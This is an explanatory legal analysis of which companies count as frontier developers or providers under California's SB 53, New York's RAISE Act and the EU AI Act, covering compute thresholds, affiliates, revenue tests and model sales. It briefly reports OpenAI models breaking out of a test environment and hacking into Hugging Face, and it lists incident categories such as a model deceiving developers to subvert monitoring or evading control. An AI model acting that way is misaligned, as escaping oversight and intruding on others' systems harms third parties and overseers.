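# Who counts as the frontier developer under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act

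## The three laws and what depends on being the developer

California, New York and the European Union each have a law that places safety and transparency duties on the companies behind the most powerful AI models. California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called by its bill number, SB 53. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The EU's is the AI Act, a much wider law with a part on general-purpose models.

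The three laws mostly require companies to write down how they deal with risk, give that information to the public or a regulator, and report certain accidents. None of them makes a company wait for a regulator's approval before it releases a model. New York's comes closest, since the largest developers may not operate a frontier model in the state until they have filed a statement identifying themselves.

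These duties fall on the "frontier developer" in the two states and the "provider" in the EU. A firm that trains a model and sells it under its own name will usually know whether the term applies to it, but a corporate group that divides the work among several companies, or a firm that adapts someone else's model, may not.

### Training, training compute and corporate groups

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, computers run many examples through the model, compare its output with a target, and adjust the weights slightly each time. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts at a task are scored and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts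 more likely.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), though the state laws also count operations on whole numbers. The laws state these quantities in powers of ten, so 10^26 is ten times 10^25 and a thousand times 10^23. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for training a model with one billion parameters on large datasets. Compute is a convenient measure for a law because a company can estimate it before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only later. It is also a rough measure, and the EU rules allow exceptions to it.

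Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a model's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly bill containing the 2026 rewrite of the RAISE Act, has the same rule. A developer therefore cannot lower the total by splitting its own training into stages.

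A company is a legal person separate from its owners. A parent company controls another company, its subsidiary, typically through a majority of the voting shares. The state laws use the broader term "affiliate". One person is an affiliate of another if it controls the other, is under the other's control, or has the same controller, directly or through intermediaries. A subsidiary's affiliates thus include its parent, its parent's parent, and its sister companies. Each company in a group generally still has its own contracts, debts and legal duties.

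An invented corporate group shows why this matters. The parent has revenue of $40 billion. One subsidiary, the lab, has no revenue and trains a general-purpose model with 3×10^26 FLOP. Another subsidiary, the product company, fine-tunes that model with a further 10^25 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the original compute, and sells the result in San Francisco, New York and Paris. Customers would probably think of the group as one firm with one model, but legally it is three companies, and the lab that trained the original model is separate from the companies that have the revenue and the customers.

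### What California and New York require

SB 53 and the RAISE Act share most of their wording because New York's legislature repealed its 2025 text and enacted one very close to California's. Both apply to frontier models, which are foundation models (models with broad training data, a general-purpose design and a wide range of possible tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The person who trained the model or initiated the training is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

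New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research on AI. SB 53 has neither provision.

Nearly all the duties refer to catastrophic risk, which has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

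- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has some basic duties. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The basic report need only give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer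 can put all of this in the model card or system card that it publishes anyway.

Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, of which there are four kinds. The first is theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control over a model with the same result. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is deception by a model that subverts its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Only the fourth can occur before anyone is harmed, so stealing a frontier model's weights is not a reportable incident by itself.

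The two states differ most on the deadline for reporting incidents. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York gives it 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

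Frontier developers of any size also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though a reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation. Unlike New York's article, California's law bars frontier developers from preventing employees responsible for handling critical-incident risk from disclosing serious dangers or violations of SB 53, or punishing them for doing so.

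Large frontier developers have considerably more duties, mainly to publish a frontier AI framework that describes how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from the company's use of its own models. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

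Most important, the developer has to comply with the framework it writes, so the state can enforce the company's own promises. New York requires a description "in detail", a phrase that California's text does not include. The effect of that difference will depend on the regulator.

A large frontier developer's transparency reports must also summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which matters because a lab may rely on a powerful model for months before any customer sees it. These summaries are normally due every three months. In California the developer may set another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it. Both states exempt the summaries from public-records requests. Only large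 developers face the two laws' civil penalties, and in New York only they must file the disclosure statement.

### What the EU requires

The EU duties start at a much lower level of compute. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. These criteria are only an indication, because a model above the compute threshold may be too narrow to qualify and one below it may be general enough.

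The duties rest on the provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Any provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation, on its architecture, training, data and energy use among other things, for the EU's AI Office to request;
- give companies that build the model into their own products the information they need to understand its abilities and limits;
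- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have reserved their rights;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content;
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is established elsewhere.

Providers of truly free and open-source models can escape the documentation duties and the representative, but the copyright policy and the training summary remain.

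The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that match those of the most advanced models, and therefore classes it as a model with systemic risk. The open-source exemptions do not apply to these models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model by standard methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

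The 10^25 FLOP threshold is only a presumption. A provider whose model meets it may argue in its notification that the model lacks the relevant capabilities or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end. If it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider that waits for the decision before starting work risks already being out of compliance. The Commission can also designate a model that never reached the threshold.

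Neither EU tier depends on revenue. A start-up with no sales and a model of 2×10^25 FLOP must meet the full set of EU obligations once it places the model on the market, while the same model falls below the compute threshold in California and New York. The EU also places a direct legal duty on that provider to mitigate systemic risk, whereas the state laws mainly hold a company to the commitments in its own framework.

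| Status | Line | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Every frontier developer** (California, New York) | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Basic transparency report at deployment; incident reports (15 days in California, 72 hours in New York, 24 hours for imminent danger); no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; whistleblower protection (California) |
| **Large frontier developers only** (California, New York) | The same, plus revenue above $500 million with affiliates | All of the above; published safety framework; risk-assessment summaries in transparency reports; reports on internal use; anonymous internal reporting channel (California); disclosure statement (New York) |
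| **Provider of a general-purpose AI model** (EU) | Indicatively, more than 10^23 FLOP | Technical documentation; information for downstream companies; copyright policy; training-data summary; EU representative if based elsewhere |
| **Provider of a model with systemic risk** (EU) | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or by designation | All of the above, without open-source exemptions; notification within two weeks; evaluation; risk assessment and mitigation; incident reports; cybersecurity |

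The model in the hypothetical group exceeds every compute threshold in the table. Its 3×10^26 FLOP is three times the states' threshold and thirty times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The companies are harder to classify. The lab has no revenue of its own, but its parent's revenue is eighty times the $500 million threshold. The product company's 10^25 FLOP, taken alone, is a tenth of the states' threshold for a frontier model.

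### Where the laws stand in December 2026

California's SB 53, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, has been in force since January 2026 and is the only one of the two state laws in operation. Its duties add to those under other laws, so the state can still use its older legal tools. In November 2026 the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over an episode in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, which a state can bring without proving that a company is a frontier developer. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that two days after the suit, California published recommendations for further legislation,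 including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers.

New York's duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to a note in the codified text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). That text has the same ten section headings as A. 9449. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), which relies on a summary by the law firm Wiley.

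DIGIT, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, will administer the RAISE Act. On 10 November it opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by the day the law takes effect. The department has already set quarterly deadlines for the summaries on internal use, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the act (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026).

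Illinois's SB 315 is a third state law of the same basic design and also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes its requirements as similar to those of the other two, plus independent safety audits. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The law firm Crowell & Moring considers them a de facto national standard for the most advanced developers.

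The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office offered to work with providers, in particular those that had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date from which it would enforce the duties in full, with fines if necessary, so a provider that launches a model in December 2026 has no grace period. Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 still have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

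### Federal attempts to override state law

A federal statute can pre-empt (displace) state law, and SB 53 expressly gives way to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. As of early December 2026 there is no such statute for frontier AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces most of the federal government's attempts to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Executive Order 14365 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and cut off states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband programme. A White House framework in March 2026 called for a light national standard.

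On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the Electronic Privacy Information Center's argument that neither a president nor the FTC has the power to pre-empt state law. The closest court case has not settled the point. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's act, but Colorado replaced it in May 2026 before any judge had ruled.

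Congress could preempt the state laws, which the executive branch perhaps cannot do. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which sets tiers of duties by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold as in the state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding their own substantive duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Risk transparency and incident reporting make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

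That version may change. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline that changes the clause to "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

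The argument continued at a panel in Washington on 1 December. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, on the proposed three-year ban: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The head of a technology trade group answered that companies need one standard they can follow in all 50 states. A federal floor would not give them that, because New York could presumably keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal one were longer, and a developer would then have to satisfy both. Trahan had not released the full text of her new version by the end of November, and somebody would still have to decide which state rules count as more protective.

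## The California and New York test: the person who trained the model

California and New York define a frontier developer in the same words, as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on that model to exceed 10^26 operations. California wrote the definition first, and New York adopted it through *S. 8828*, the Senate version of the Assembly bill that rewrote the RAISE Act.

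No court in either state appears to have interpreted this definition, and state enforcement suits may not lead to a ruling. California's case against OpenAI does not depend on the definition. Only large frontier developers face civil penalties, and most of them clearly meet it. An employee's suit could raise the question first, because SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue frontier developers of any size and allows the court to award attorney's fees to those who win. A small lab that dismisses a safety engineer might then have to argue that it is not a frontier developer.

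### When a company becomes a frontier developer

Neither law defines "train". In ordinary usage, the company that trains a model is the one whose staff choose the data, write the code and run the job. The phrase "initiated the training of" also covers someone who causes a run to begin without carrying it out.

The words "intends to use" affect when a company becomes a frontier developer. Suppose a company begins a run planned at 2×10^26 FLOP and has used 10^25 after the first week. It seems to be a frontier developer already, because it has initiated the training and intends to use more than enough compute, even though it has used only a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold so far.

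The company could reply that no frontier model exists after one week, because both laws define a frontier model as a foundation model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. But this reading would make "intends to use" nearly redundant, because by the time a model exceeds that threshold, whoever trained it will usually have used the compute. Courts tend to avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless. New York's filing rule also suggests that developer status begins earlier. A large frontier developer may not "develop" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which would be an odd rule if developer status came only at the end of development.

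The California Legislature evidently expected some companies to be unsure whether the definition covered them. The state's Department of Technology must review the definition every year and consider how far a person can tell, before training starts, whether it will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Outside verification will be difficult while the test includes a company's intentions, which are mostly recorded in internal plans and budgets.

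A company's status as a frontier developer can change with its plans. If it intends to use 2×10^26 FLOP but abandons the run at 4×10^25, it has not trained a frontier model and no longer intends to. That status should lapse, though neither law has a rule for ending it. Conversely, if a company plans a run of 8×10^25 FLOP and later decides to add 3×10^25 of reinforcement learning, it becomes a frontier developer when it makes that decision or, at the latest, when the total passes 10^26.

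A developer that gains this status during training has few duties at first, because the transparency report is not due until deployment. California's whistleblower rules matter more during training. They refer to dangers from a "foundation model", a term with no compute threshold, so once the employer counts as a frontier developer, they can protect an employee who reports a danger from a partly trained model.

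A company probably remains a frontier developer after it finishes training a model. In *California SB 53*, a compliance guide from the law firm Nelson Mullins, Acheson and Epstein (2025) conclude that a company that qualifies for a model remains subject to the act for that model. They cite no provision for this, but "has trained" describes a past event, which later events do not undo.

A developer doesn't have to sell or release a model to meet the definition. The lab in the invented corporate group has no revenue and no customers, but it is a frontier developer because it trained a model with 3×10^26 FLOP. It would be one even if the group kept the model for its own engineers.

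### Who counts as a "person"

New York defines a person through a long list that includes individuals, partnerships, joint ventures, corporations and committees, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, contains the same list. A later rewrite kept the list but replaced most of the text around it.

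SB 53 does not define "person", and an applicable definition is hard to find elsewhere in California law. Section 18 of the Corporations Code, as quoted in California Corporate & Securities Law's *Multifarious Meanings of "Person"* (2017), includes "a corporation as well as a natural person", but it governs only that code. SB 53's developer rules are in the Business and Professions Code, whose own definitions apply chapter by chapter. The definition in the unfair-competition chapter, reproduced in Casemine's *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 17201*, includes corporations, firms, partnerships and "other organizations of persons". The antitrust chapter's definition, in FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code* (2025), has a similar but shorter list. Neither extends to SB 53's chapter.

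The California definition of "person" closest to New York's is in the state's Political Reform Act. Justia's *CA Govt Code § 82047* (2025) shows nearly the same list, including groups acting in concert, but this definition too is from a statute other than SB 53. Unless the general provisions of the Business and Professions Code define "person", a court would have to rely on the word's ordinary legal meaning and on SB 53 itself.

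SB 53's wording should be enough to establish that a "person" can be a company. Its definition of an affiliate uses "person" for both parent companies and subsidiaries, and the law refers to the officers and directors of a large frontier developer. The drafters wrote "natural person" where they meant a human being, as in the rule that a transparency report must give people a way to contact the developer.

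The difference between the states matters when several companies work together without forming a new one. The RAISE Act does not define "acting in concert", but the phrase is familiar from rules on company takeovers. Public.Law's *Financial Code section 31048* reproduces a California rule that treats two or more persons acting in concert as a single person when they acquire control of another. Such a rule prevents buyers from avoiding the law by splitting a purchase. Applied to AI, it would presumably treat companies that coordinate a training run as one person and add up their compute.

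The phrase is better read as covering collaborations between otherwise independent firms, with companies in the same corporate group treated as separate persons. Read literally, it could make a whole group one person, since a parent and its subsidiaries coordinate constantly. But New York separately adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own, which would have little purpose if the developer were already the entire group.

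New York's regulator may be able to clarify this before a court does. The act authorises the new office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt rules implementing it, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority as broad. In California, only the legislature can change the definitions.

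### Contractors, cloud companies and shared training

Suppose a bank hires a specialist firm to train a general-purpose model with 2×10^26 FLOP, using the bank's data and instructions. The specialist trained the model and used the compute, so it is a frontier developer. The bank initiated the training. The amended RAISE Act's definition includes initiating training, whereas the June 2025 bill applied only to a person that "has trained" a model.

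It is less clear that the bank also "used" the compute. The word fits well enough if the bank pays for the machines and directs the work. If it orders a finished model at a fixed price, it could argue that only the contractor used any computing power. But that reading would leave "initiated" with little effect, because the typical person who initiates training without doing it is a client like this one. The bank is probably a frontier developer too, although a court could disagree.

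One model can therefore have two frontier developers, because both laws refer to "a person" who trained or initiated the training. Both companies may then have the same duties. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models", but neither law specifies whether a model belongs to the company that trained it or the company that owns it. The bank and the contractor might both report an incident, or each might expect the other to do so. Their contract can divide the work between them, but it does not bind the state.

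Delivering the model to the bank may also count as deploying it, because the bank is a third party. The exception for development and evaluation would cover sending the bank a test version. It fits poorly when the bank receives finished weights for use in its business, so a cautious contractor would publish a transparency report before delivering them.

Renting compute from a cloud company is an easier case. The cloud company owns the chips and keeps them running, while its customer designs the model, chooses the data and starts the job. In ordinary language, the customer trains the model and uses the computing power. The June 2025 bill gives this reading some support. It valued compute at average US cloud prices, as reasonably assessed by "the person doing the training", which suggests that the drafters saw the buyer of compute as the one who trains. A cloud company would be more likely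 to count as the developer if its own engineers helped to run the training, or if it commissioned the model in exchange for rights to it.

If two companies train a model through a joint company, the joint company is the person who trained the model. Its owners might also be frontier developers if they ordered the training run and took part in it. New York's law lists joint ventures by name, so the result there does not depend on whether the owners registered a separate corporation.

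The test is harder to apply when labs share a training run without forming a joint company. Suppose two labs each contribute 6×10^25 FLOP to one model, for a total of 1.2×10^26. The total exceeds the 10^26 threshold but neither lab's share does, and the definition refers to the compute that "the person" has used. In New York the two labs are a group acting in concert, so the regulator can treat them as one person that used the full 1.2×10^26.

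In California, each lab could argue that it falls short of the compute threshold. The state would have several answers, though none is certain. SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, and two labs that run a job jointly could each be said to use all of its compute. Under general partnership law, firms that carry on a business for profit as co-owners may also form a partnership without intending to, and that partnership could be the person who trained the model. This argument would not help with a non-commercial research project. The missing definition of "person" could matter most here.

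A handover during training raises a similar problem. Suppose one lab begins a run planned at 2×10^26 FLOP, runs out of money at 7×10^25 and sells the partly trained model to a rival. The rival finishes training with another 6×10^25, bringing the total to 1.3×10^26. If the rival had used more than 10^26 itself, it would be a frontier developer regardless of the seller's compute. Because it used less, its status depends on whether the seller's compute counts towards the rival's total, which is also the main question for companies that modify someone else's model.

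The seller initiated the training and, at the time, intended to use enough compute. The laws do not specify when to test that intention. If the test applies at the start of the run, the seller remains a frontier developer of a model that it neither finished nor owns. If it applies when the model passes 10^26, the seller is not a frontier developer, because by then it had used too little compute and did not intend to use more. If a court also refused to add the seller's compute to the rival's, the frontier model would have no frontier developer. New York could call the two labs a group acting in concert if they planned the handover together, but that is a strained description of a distress sale.

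### When a developer or its model is sold

In the simplest transfer, a technology group buys all the shares of a lab. The lab is still the same legal person, and still the person who trained its models. The buyer becomes an affiliate, so its revenue counts in deciding whether the lab is a large frontier developer. Owning the lab does not make the buyer a frontier developer, though the buyer may become one if its executives order the next training run.

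A merger can have the same result if the lab merges into the buyer and ceases to exist, because American corporate law generally passes the lab's debts and duties to the surviving company. Neither AI law has a provision on mergers, but a court would very likely treat the surviving company as standing in the lab's place, since otherwise a company could lose its status as a frontier developer by merging. In many acquisitions, though, the target merges with an empty subsidiary of the buyer and survives as a company.

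The gap is larger when the company that trained a model sells only the weights. The buyer has neither trained the model nor initiated its training, so if it offers the model unchanged to its own customers, it does not meet the definition for that model, however large it is. It owes no transparency report or incident reports.

The seller must publish a transparency report before the sale, because supplying the weights to a third party for use is deployment. After the sale, it has little ability to comply with its remaining duties, because it doesn't control the model and may never hear about an incident. It could also argue that a model it has sold is no longer one of "its frontier models". As a result, nobody may be in a position to perform those duties.

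Under the New York legislature's June 2025 bill, the trainer of a frontier model could transfer its full intellectual property rights, including the right to resell it, to a buyer. If the trainer kept none of those rights, the buyer became the large developer and took on the law's responsibilities from then on. A trainer that kept a right to use the model, or merely licensed it to someone else, would have remained the large developer.

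That rule is missing from the amended act. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the governor signed the June text on 19 December 2025 after negotiating a further amendment, which lawmakers introduced on 6 January 2026. The amended text addresses transfers only by requiring a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement when a frontier model changes ownership.

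A buyer could argue that the legislature removed the transfer rule on purpose, knowing that developers sell models. But the rule is at least as likely to have disappeared because New York adopted California's wording, which never had one. The reason may not matter much, because courts are reluctant to restore a sentence that legislators have taken out.

New York might still have a claim against a buyer under one loosely drafted sentence. It penalises "any person" that develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" partly in New York for failing to file a disclosure statement, and a buyer that runs the model there does operate it. But the act never defines "large frontier model", and the penalty concerns a filing "as required by this section". The section requires filings from large frontier developers, so a buyer that is not one would have a good defence.

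The legal outcome is harder to predict when a deal transfers more than the weights. A buyer that also takes over the lab's staff, data centres and customers may look like a continuation of the seller, and courts sometimes hold such buyers responsible for a seller's obligations. If a company instead hired most of a lab's researchers and licensed its models without buying the lab, the lab would keep its status as a frontier developer but have few people left to do the work. The company would acquire that status only by training a frontier model or starting to train one.

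### New York's limits on place and academic research

The RAISE Act applies based on the model's link to New York, regardless of where the developer has its headquarters. The act covers a model trained in Texas once its developer makes it available to customers in New York.

The limits of this rule are untested. A model might count as partly developed in New York because a few of its engineers live there, or as operating there because its servers or users are in the state. A model that a Texas company trains and uses entirely in Texas appears to be outside the act, whatever its size.

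SB 53 has no equivalent clause. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes California's law as applying to developers that train or initiate training in California, but the statute contains no such limit. Read literally, SB 53 covers a frontier developer anywhere. California courts would narrow that reach, because they ordinarily presume that a state statute does not regulate conduct wholly outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to. A developer that sells access to Californians could not easily rely on this presumption. The Texas company with no California customers or staff would have a much stronger case, but it would have to make an argument that New York's text makes unnecessary.

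New York's academic exemption is narrower than it was in the June 2025 bill, which did not require the institution to be in the state. A Massachusetts university that trained a frontier model and released it to New Yorkers would now be a frontier developer even if the project were purely academic. New York universities are exempt only "to the extent" that they are doing academic research. A university that sold access to its research model could lose the exemption for that commercial activity, and a company founded by its professors would not be exempt because it is not a college.

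The RAISE Act separately exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power for research in New York. The act's definition of a person probably also excludes government bodies, because it ends with any "other nongovernmental organization". SB 53 has no academic exemption, so a private university that trains a frontier model has the basic duties of any frontier developer. SB 53 does not define "person", so it is less clear whether the word covers a public institution such as the University of California.

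## The $500 million revenue test and the affiliates it counts

California and New York use the same revenue test to determine whether a company that has trained a frontier model must publish a safety framework and whether the state can fine it.

The calculation starts with the frontier developer, then adds its affiliates, the people and companies linked to it by control. In the invented group, the affiliates are the parent and the product company. If a holding company controlled the parent, everything else under the holding company would count too.

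The last step is to add up the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates for the preceding calendar year and compare the sum with $500 million. An affiliate's revenue counts in full. If the group also owned 60% of a supermarket chain with sales of $3 billion, the whole $3 billion would go into the sum. The revenue of an investor that owns 30% of a lab without controlling it does not count.

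Neither law defines "gross revenues". The phrase ordinarily means income before costs, so a lab can qualify as large while losing money. Nothing in the test limits it to revenue from AI or from customers in the state, so the supermarket's grocery sales count. Money from investors is not revenue, so a lab that raises $4 billion and sells nothing has gross revenues of zero.

Sales between affiliates are harder to count. Suppose a lab licenses its model to a sister company for $200 million, the sister company sells access to the public for $400 million, and no other company in the group has revenue. The two companies' revenues add up to $600 million, but group accounts normally cancel out internal sales, which leaves $400 million. The word "collectively" in the definition supports the lower figure, because the group received only $400 million from outside, but a regulator could argue that the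 law adds up each company's gross revenue. New York's regulator could settle this by rule.

Counting an affiliate's revenue does not make the affiliate a frontier developer. In the invented group, the parent's $40 billion in revenue moves the lab into the upper tier but does not change the parent's status. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law, and being in the same group as the developer does not change that.

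The test doesn't combine affiliates' compute either. If two sister labs independently train separate models with 6×10^25 FLOP each, neither has trained a frontier model, regardless of their parent's revenue.

### What "control" means

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), or S. 8828, defines sixteen terms but not "control", and SB 53 does not define it either. Other California statutes define the term. Public.Law's *Financial Code section 1470* reproduces a banking provision that defines an affiliate in nearly the same words and refers to another section for the meaning of control.

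Courts usually give an undefined legal term its established meaning. In US corporate and securities law, control generally means the power to direct a company's management and policies, or to cause someone else to direct them. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules, this power can come from voting shares, a contract or another source. California's Corporations Code has a shorter version of this definition. So does the cybersecurity regulation of New York's Department of Financial Services, so the staff who will administer the RAISE Act already know it.

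Under this formula, an owner with most of the votes almost always has control, as does an investor with the right to appoint most of the directors. Without either, control depends on the facts. Some statutes presume control at a set share of the voting stock, though the company can rebut the presumption. The threshold is 10% in New York's corporate takeover law, 20% in Delaware's, and more than 25% in the federal Investment Company Act. None of these thresholds automatically applies to the AI laws.

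A campaign-finance rule of the FPPC, California's political ethics regulator, has more practical detail. Its signs of shared management and control include the same people owning and managing both businesses, mixed funds, and regular sharing of offices or employees. It also links two entities if one owner holds at least 50% of each. That threshold matters for a joint company with two equal owners. Both would be controlling owners under the campaign-finance rule, but it is harder to show that either has the power to direct management, because each can block a decision and neither can impose one.

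Commercial leverage normally does not amount to control. A cloud company that supplies all of a lab's chips could ruin the lab by ending the contract, but it doesn't choose the lab's managers or set its policies. An investor whose contract lets it set the annual budget and dismiss the chief executive would be much closer to control.

### Four cases with numbers

If the lab in the invented group has no revenue in 2026 and its parent has $40 billion, the lab is a large frontier developer for all of 2027. The parent's published accounts may already include the product company's sales, in which case adding them again would double-count them, but the total exceeds $500 million either way. The group therefore can't avoid the classification by putting the model in a subsidiary with no revenue.

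An independent lab with a large minority investor is a harder case. Suppose the lab earned $120 million, and a technology company with $200 billion in revenue owns 30% of it. The founders own the rest and elect the whole board. The investor can veto a sale of the lab, a common protection for minority shareholders, but it can't direct the lab's management. It is therefore not an affiliate, and the lab's total stays at $120 million.

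If the investor could instead appoint three of the five directors, it would control the lab, and the total would rise to $200.12 billion. One clause in a shareholders' agreement would therefore multiply the total by more than 1,600. That agreement may be private, and the lab is the first to interpret it. New York's disclosure statement covers ownership, but a lab that concludes it is not large will not file one.

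Both laws count the past revenue of a developer and "its affiliates" without specifying when the companies must have been affiliates, so it is unclear how to count revenue after a mid-year sale. One reading counts the revenue of the lab's current affiliates for the whole preceding year. The other counts only what each company earned while it was an affiliate.

Suppose a company with revenue of $700 million a year, spread evenly through the year, buys a lab on 1 October 2027. The lab has revenue of $60 million in 2026 and $80 million in 2027. Separately, a group with revenue of $3 billion a year, not counting its lab, spins off the lab on 1 April 2027 and keeps no control. That lab has revenue of $30 million in 2026 and $40 million in 2027, and stays small afterwards.

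| Event | Today's affiliates, whole preceding year | Only revenue earned while affiliated |
|---|---|---|
| **Purchase, 1 October 2027** | $760 million, so the lab is large from the day of the deal | $60 million for the rest of 2027 and $255 million for 2028, so the lab becomes large only in 2029 |
| **Spin-off, 1 April 2027** | $30 million, so the lab stops being large that day | $3.03 billion for the rest of 2027 and $790 million for 2028, so the lab stays large until the end of 2028 |

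The two readings differ by 15 months for the purchase and 21 months for the spin-off. The first fits the wording better, since "its affiliates" most naturally means the ones the lab has now, and it also matches the lab's present resources. But under this reading, a group could spin off a lab shortly before the lab releases a risky model and so free it from the heavier duties. The group's revenue would still count if it kept control through votes or a contract. SB 53's instruction to construe the law liberally doesn't settle the question, because the first reading covers more companies after a purchase and the second covers more after a spin-off.

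The last case is an independent lab that earns $90 million in 2025 and $545 million in 2026. Its 2026 revenue passes $500 million in mid-December, but its status does not change then because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, which is still 2025. On 1 January 2027 the preceding year is 2026, and the lab becomes a large frontier developer in both states.

Neither law gives such a lab a grace period. On 1 January, about two and a half weeks after passing the threshold, it needs a published framework in both states and a disclosure statement in New York. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) advises developers approaching the thresholds to prepare well in advance. A lab that ends the year close to $500 million may not know on 1 January whether it passed the threshold, because its accountants will still be working out December's revenue.

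A model's release date can matter too. If the lab releases a frontier model on 30 December, it needs only the basic transparency report, but from 2 January the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. A lab that grows even faster can stay in the lower tier for longer. If it starts selling in January 2026 and earns $2 billion by December, it does not count as large at any point in 2026.

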